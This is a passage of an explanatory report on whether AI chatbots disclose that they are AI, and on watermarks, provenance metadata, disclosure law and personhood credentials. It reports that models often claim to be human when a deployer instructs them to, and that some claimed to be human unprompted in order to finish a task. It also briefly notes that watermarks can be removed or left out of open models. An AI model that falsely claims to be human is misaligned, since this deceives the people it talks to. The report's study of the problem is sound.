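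The scenarios make more sense if models answer in ways that keep their roles believable. A companion or service assistant can disclose that it is an AI and still do its job, but a dating match cannot. Diep's personas roughly fit this explanation too, since software can give financial advice but cannot have operated on patients for 25 years. However, Diep used only one description of each profession, so some other difference in the wording could be responsible.

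The large effect of a direct question's phrasing points to gaps in training. The deployer's instructions and the role stay the same however the user asks, so neither obeying the instructions nor playing the role explains the effect. A model that had firmly learned to disclose should recognise "Are you a bot?" in most of its forms. Gausen and colleagues conclude that developers have not made disclosure a systematic priority, and the high disclosure rates without a persona suggest that they could achieve it. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 also suggests that training matters, although the two models differ in many other ways.

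Wynne's result raises another possibility, that models say whatever helps them finish the task. If a person is more likely to cooperate with a human, a model focused only on the task has a reason to claim to be human. This behavior would be harder to correct with better instructions, because the seven models lied without being told to.

These causes probably work together, and they need different remedies. Training models on thousands of questions from real people should help with unusual wordings, and the *RealityTest* team has published its written questions. That training would do little when a deployer tells a model to hide that it is an AI, which calls for the adversarial training that Gausen and colleagues describe.

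### Newer models

The newest models in *RealityTest* date from the first half of 2026, and their developers have since replaced several of them. OpenAI has released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The percentages above therefore don't reliably predict how a newly installed Jane would answer.

Newer models may well disclose that they are AI more often when they have an ordinary role and no instruction to hide it, if developers continue the improvement seen between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. There is less reason to expect disclosure when a deployer tells them to hide it, because the models that disclosed most often by default also followed that instruction. General progress on safety may not help either. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to harmful requests, such as requests to commit fraud, but this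 improvement may not extend to a request to play a friendly shop assistant called Jane, which does not look harmful.

Testing each new model would take little time or effort. The institute released its code with *RealityTest* so that others could run the test on new models, and collecting 60,000 answers from one model took about 50 minutes. A deployer should also test the exact system prompt it plans to use, since a model that always discloses as a plain assistant may seldom do so when given the persona Jane.

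## Can watermarks replace disclosure?

A model's answer to "Are you a bot?" depends heavily on its role and instructions. A watermark avoids this problem because the developer puts a statistical or hidden signal in the output. Software can look for the signal later, whether the text admits to coming from an AI or claims to come from a person. If every AI left such a mark, a shop might argue that it didn't need to tell customers Jane is an AI.

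### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one partly at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, showed how to hide a signal in these picks. Researchers still use their scheme as a standard example, as in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026). If we treat each token as a whole word, it works like this:

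1. The software combines the previous word with a secret key and uses the result to mark a share γ (gamma) of the vocabulary as favoured. The favoured words change at every step and look random to anyone without the key.
2. The model raises the score of every favoured word by a fixed amount, then picks a word as usual.
3. A detector with the same key works out which words were favoured at each step and counts how many of them the text contains. It doesn't need access to the model.

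Suppose Jane has written "Your refund will arrive", and the model gives "soon" and "shortly" equal probability of coming next. If the watermark favours only "soon", the increase that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used in one experiment makes it about 7.4 times as likely as "shortly", or 88% against 12%. After a different word, the watermark might favour "shortly" instead. The increase has almost no effect where only one word fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack". This protects the quality of the text, but predictable passages carry hardly any signal as a result.

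Someone writing without the key will use favoured words about as often as chance predicts. The detector measures how far a text departs from that:

z = (favoured − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the length of the text in words, γT is the number of favoured words expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number. If γ is 0.5 and 65% of the words in a marked text are favoured, a 200-word text has 130 favoured words, compared with 100 expected by chance, so z = 30/√50, or about 4.2. A 20-word chat reply has 13, compared with 10 expected by chance, so z = 3/√5, or about 1.3.

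| Length | Favoured words | Expected by chance | z | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 13 | 10 | 1.3 | 9% |
| 100 words | 65 | 50 | 3.0 | 0.13% |
| 200 words | 130 | 100 | 4.2 | About 1 in 90,000 |
| 400 words | 260 | 200 | 6.0 | About 1 in a billion |

A text must be four times as long to double its z. Kirchenbauer and colleagues count a text as marked when z is above 4, a threshold that should wrongly flag about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. A text in which 65% of the words are favoured needs about 178 words to reach that threshold.

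A stronger lean towards favoured words makes the watermark detectable in shorter texts. In one of the paper's tests, texts of 200 tokens contained about 160 favoured tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of 500 texts. Most of the missed texts were predictable, often because the model was repeating something it had memorised. But even with 80% favoured words, a 20-word reply would score only 2.7.

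### SynthID and its live trial

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed a family of watermarks called SynthID for text, images, video and audio. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the text version, which holds a knockout tournament for each new word instead of raising the scores of favoured words. In the paper's illustration, the software draws eight candidates using the model's own probabilities, with repeats allowed. The key and the last few words of the text determine each candidate's random score, 0 or 1, for each round. The higher scorer in each pair advances, with ties broken at random, and the winner after three rounds becomes the next word. The researchers generally used 30 rounds.

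A text written this way contains unusually many high-scoring words, which a detector with the key can measure. But a word's average probability, across all the random scores the key might produce, is still the probability the model gave it, so the watermark doesn't push the model towards any particular vocabulary.

To test whether readers would notice a loss of quality, the researchers sent a random share of queries to a watermarked version of Gemini, Google's chatbot, and an equal number to the ordinary version. They analysed about 20 million responses. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, which could easily be chance. In a separate test on a smaller model, the watermark slowed text generation by less than 1%.

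The trial is good evidence that a company can watermark text at scale without annoying its users. It did not measure how often Google could recognise the text after people had copied, cut or edited it. Like Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme, SynthID needs long texts in which the model has several plausible options for the next word. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to have fewer such options, which leaves less room for a watermark.

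Jane's replies are hard to watermark because they are short and full of order numbers, delivery dates and policy wording that she can't vary. Someone with the whole conversation could check ten 20-word replies together, as 200 words of text. But a service assistant repeats itself, and a detector should count a repeated phrase only once, or it might mistake a repetitive human for an AI. The customer may also have ended the chat before there is enough text to test.

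### Audio watermarks and signed metadata

Audio has more room for a watermark than text does. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that SynthID places an inaudible signal in a recording's frequencies and that the detector can identify which segments carry it. Heavy compression or editing makes detection less accurate.

Checking a recording is easier than checking a call as it happens. Gausen and colleagues describe detection in live audio as unsolved, because the software has to work quickly and efficiently. In a voice-cloning scam, a relative may have only minutes to decide whether to send money, so a result the next day would mainly help the police.

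Provenance metadata is signed information attached to a file that records how it was made. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The tool that makes an image writes a short record of what it did, adds a digital fingerprint of the image and signs both with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether someone has since changed the image. Camera makers use the same standard, so metadata can also support a claim that a photograph is real.

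A valid signature in a file's metadata is much more conclusive than a high z-score from a watermark detector. But metadata is stored alongside the content and is easily lost when a file moves between services, whereas a watermark is part of the pixels or sound. A file that has lost its metadata looks the same as one that never had any. A chat window usually has no file to attach metadata to.

### Detection rates and false alarms

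The best recent figures are for images. Rijo reports that in an October 2025 paper, DeepMind researchers detected 99.72% of images marked with a variant of SynthID, even after the most damaging of the alterations they tried. They wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked images. The next best method detected 83.37% of marked images. These results come from Google's own testing, and the documents for its public detector give no error rates.

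Less evidence is available for text watermarks. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that Claude uses a version of SynthID's text method, but gives no detection rates. It acknowledges that detection works poorly on small samples and that code and factual passages carry less of the mark.

False alarms may be more common than the formula for z predicts. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) measured a false-alarm rate for Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test that was consistently above the theoretical one. The formula uses a bell curve to approximate something closer to a series of coin tosses, and the approximation is worst for short texts. For the 20-word reply, the bell curve gives a 9% chance that an unmarked text would score as high, but an exact calculation gives 13%.

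False alarms matter more when the base rate is low, whether a detector is judging texts or people are judging who is an AI. Suppose 1% of 10,000 texts carry a watermark. With a false-alarm rate of 3 in 100,000, the detector would probably flag none of the 9,900 unmarked texts. Dathathri and colleagues mostly tested detection at a looser threshold, which falsely flags 1% of unmarked texts. At that threshold, the detector would make about 99 false accusations and at most 100 correct ones. A university that plans to punish students should choose the strict threshold and accept that it will miss most short answers.

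Even a correctly detected watermark doesn't establish who is speaking. Anthropic acknowledges that a watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries a watermark because Claude chose every word, although a person may have written the original. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a company could put an AI watermark on a press release its staff drafted, just by using Claude to clean it up.

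Suppose Maria writes to her supplier in Portuguese and Claude translates the email. The translation could carry the same watermark as an email that her AI agent wrote and sent without her, so the supplier couldn't tell from the watermark which kind it was. If people treated every watermarked message as the work of a bot, they would also wrongly suspect many people writing in a second language.

### Who uses watermarks now

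Far more images and videos than texts seem to carry marks that the public can check. According to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026), 180 billion images and videos carried Google's watermark by October 2026. Rijo gives Google's figure for May as 100 billion, plus 60,000 years of audio. These are Google's own counts, and they are of little use for estimating what share of all AI-generated media carries a mark.

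In October 2026 Google let anyone who signs in upload an image, video or recording to its SynthID Detector. The detector recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company, so a negative result may only mean that another company's AI made the file. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that Apple will follow. The site doesn't accept text, so Jane's customer couldn't paste her replies into it.

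Text watermarks have spread quickly since the EU began to require them. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models that mark their text, from the old Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The mark is present even when a business uses the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. If a shop's Jane ran on one of these models, her text would carry the mark even if the shop told her to claim to be human, which is an advantage over notices.

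The public can't check for Claude's text watermark yet. Anthropic offers its detector privately to groups including regulators, the police, journalists, researchers and some businesses, and says it plans to widen access. Each company also has its own key, so a customer who didn't know which model the shop used would need access to several detectors, and would then have to interpret their scores.

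### Lost marks and unmarked models

Watermarks can disappear by accident or because someone removes them. Editing, paraphrasing and mixing a text with other writing all weaken its watermark. A weak watermark may survive light editing in a long text, but Dathathri and colleagues describe deliberate removal and forgery as open research problems. Forgery could make a person's words look like an AI's.

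Some AI-generated text never carries a watermark. Anthropic warns that certain deployer settings may make the watermark unreliable on six older models. Openly released models are a larger gap. A text watermark is usually added as the model picks each word, and whoever runs the model controls that step, so someone who downloads an open model can leave the watermark out. Fraudsters, who won't post a disclosure notice either, have the most reason to choose such a model.

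Providers could instead keep a record of everything their models write and let others search it for matches. A search might find even a 20-word reply if the wording was unusual. But Dathathri and colleagues point out that providers would have to store everyone's conversations with their models, which is a large loss of privacy just to confirm that a chat partner is an AI.

### What the law requires

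Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The marks must be effective, reliable and robust as far as technically feasible. The rule exempts AI that only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user gave it, so a spelling checker needs no watermark.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems released on or after that date. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, gave older systems until 2 December, as Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks* explains. That period has just ended, so it is too early to know how many providers comply.

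The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how providers can meet the duty. Signing is voluntary, and CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. According to the law firm Freshfields, providers must sign and time-stamp their metadata and must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Keeping logs or digital fingerprints of outputs is optional. According to the news site PPC Land, the Code accepts that text watermarks may be less reliable.

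The 200-token threshold, roughly 150 words, exempts most chat replies. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, explains that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts and that the drafters discussed the threshold with major providers. The threshold is sensible because a mark in a 20-word reply would be nearly useless. But it means that Jane's customer was never likely to learn anything from the EU's marking rules.

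The marks do not replace a notice either. Article 50(1) separately requires chatbots to be recognisable as AI, and Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reports that the Commission has explicitly said a provider's invisible mark does not satisfy the deployer's duty to label a deepfake visibly. The firm thinks the same should hold for text, which seems right, because a mark that only software can detect does not inform the reader.

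California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), postponed by a later bill, AB 853, took effect in the same week as the EU's rule. It applies to companies whose generative AI has more than a million monthly users. They must put hidden information about a file's origin in the images, video and audio their systems create, give users the option of a visible label, and offer a free tool that checks for the company's own marks. Companies that license their systems must require licensees by contract to keep the hidden marking working. The act doesn't require marks in text, so it covers a cloned voice in a recording but not a chat with Jane.

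China's labelling rules go further by giving platforms a role. Besides visible labels, providers must put a hidden label in a file's metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the provider. Platforms that distribute content must look for this label and show users a notice when they find it. If a platform finds no hidden label but sees other signs of AI, it must mark the content as suspected AI. This helps people who would never think to run a check, although platforms will sometimes mark a human's work as suspected AI.

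### Proving that someone is human

As more speakers are AI, marking the humans may become easier than marking the AI. A proof-of-personhood credential lets people show online that they are human without saying who they are. An issuer, such as a government or a company, first checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold one. The person's phone then stores the credential and sends websites cryptographic proof that it is valid when they request it. A well-designed system gives each website a different pseudonym for the person, so that websites can't combine their records to track someone. World, a project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, issues such a credential after scanning a person's irises.

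Such a system has an advantage over every kind of AI label because it doesn't need the cooperation of people who run AIs. A fraudster who would simply leave off a label can't easily forge a credential. If each person can have only one credential, a fraudster also can't use it to open 500 accounts on the same site. Because the proof reveals no name, it partly addresses EFF's worry about anonymity.

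But the credential proves only that a person holds it. That person may let a model write every message, or may have sold or lent the credential. People who have no documents, distrust the issuer or refuse to have their eyes scanned would look like bots through no fault of their own. It also seems unfair to make everyone prove they are human because some companies would rather not identify their AIs.

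### Comparing the mechanisms

The table compares these tools with notices and with a model's own answer. "Deployer" here includes a fraudster who uses someone else's model.

| Mechanism | Who must act? | Does it work during a live conversation? | Can a deployer switch it off? | Does it help someone who suspects nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark or signed metadata | The developer adds the mark, and a platform or user checks it | Rarely, because replies are short and live audio is hard to check | Usually not on a developer's own servers, but yes with an open model | Only if a platform checks automatically and shows a warning |
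| Interface notice | The deployer or platform | Yes, if the person sees or hears it | Yes | Yes, and it is the simplest way to do so |
| Model's own answer | The developer trains the model, and the user asks | Yes | With most current models, by instructing them to hide it | No, unless the model volunteers it |
| Personhood credential | An issuer, the platform and each person who wants to prove they are human | Yes, if the platform checks it at the start | A deployer can't make a false one, but can borrow one or use a platform that doesn't ask | Yes, if the platform requires it or clearly shows who has one |

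No mechanism does well in every column. Gausen and colleagues see provenance tools as useful mainly for checks afterwards and for screening by platforms.

Platforms could make watermarks much more useful by checking for them themselves. Gausen and colleagues observe that this work may currently fall on users, who have to know that a tool exists, find it and understand its result. A phone company that could recognise a watermarked synthetic voice might warn the person answering before they suspected anything. That would require reliable live detection and keys from many developers, and some people would object to software listening to their calls.

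### A service call, a scam and a companion

Suppose Jane now answers the shop's phone. The customer can't hear an audio watermark and has no file to upload. A spoken notice at the start of the call informs them immediately, and anyone who misses it can ask whether they're talking to an AI and get a truthful answer. Personhood credentials would put the burden on the wrong people, since the shop's human staff would have to prove they are human on every call. A watermark could still help a regulator who suspects the shop is hiding its AI. The regulator could get access to a detector that customers can't use, and recordings or transcripts of many calls would provide far more material to test than one reply.

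A romance scammer will not disclose the use of AI, and may use an open model that claims to be human and adds no watermark. But the workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT, and text from a commercial model may carry a watermark that survives when a worker copies it into a chat. A dating site could test for the watermark across all of an account's messages. If 65% of the words were ones the watermark favours, 200 different messages of 20 words each would give a z-score of about 19, compared with 1.3 for a single message. The site would have to treat a positive result as a reason to investigate, not as proof of fraud, because honest members also use AI to translate or to find the right words.

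Personhood credentials would make it harder for one fraudster to run hundreds of accounts, but they offer less protection against a scam compound that holds hundreds of people, because each worker could pass the check. The victim would correctly learn that the account belonged to a person, and might trust it more as a result.

Leo's user already knows that her companion is software, so a watermark or a credential tells her nothing new. A credential could prove to the company that she is human, but that doesn't help her. On most evenings, a notice when she opens the app is enough. If she begins to lose track of what Leo is and asks him, his answer is the only one of these mechanisms that addresses her doubt when she has it.
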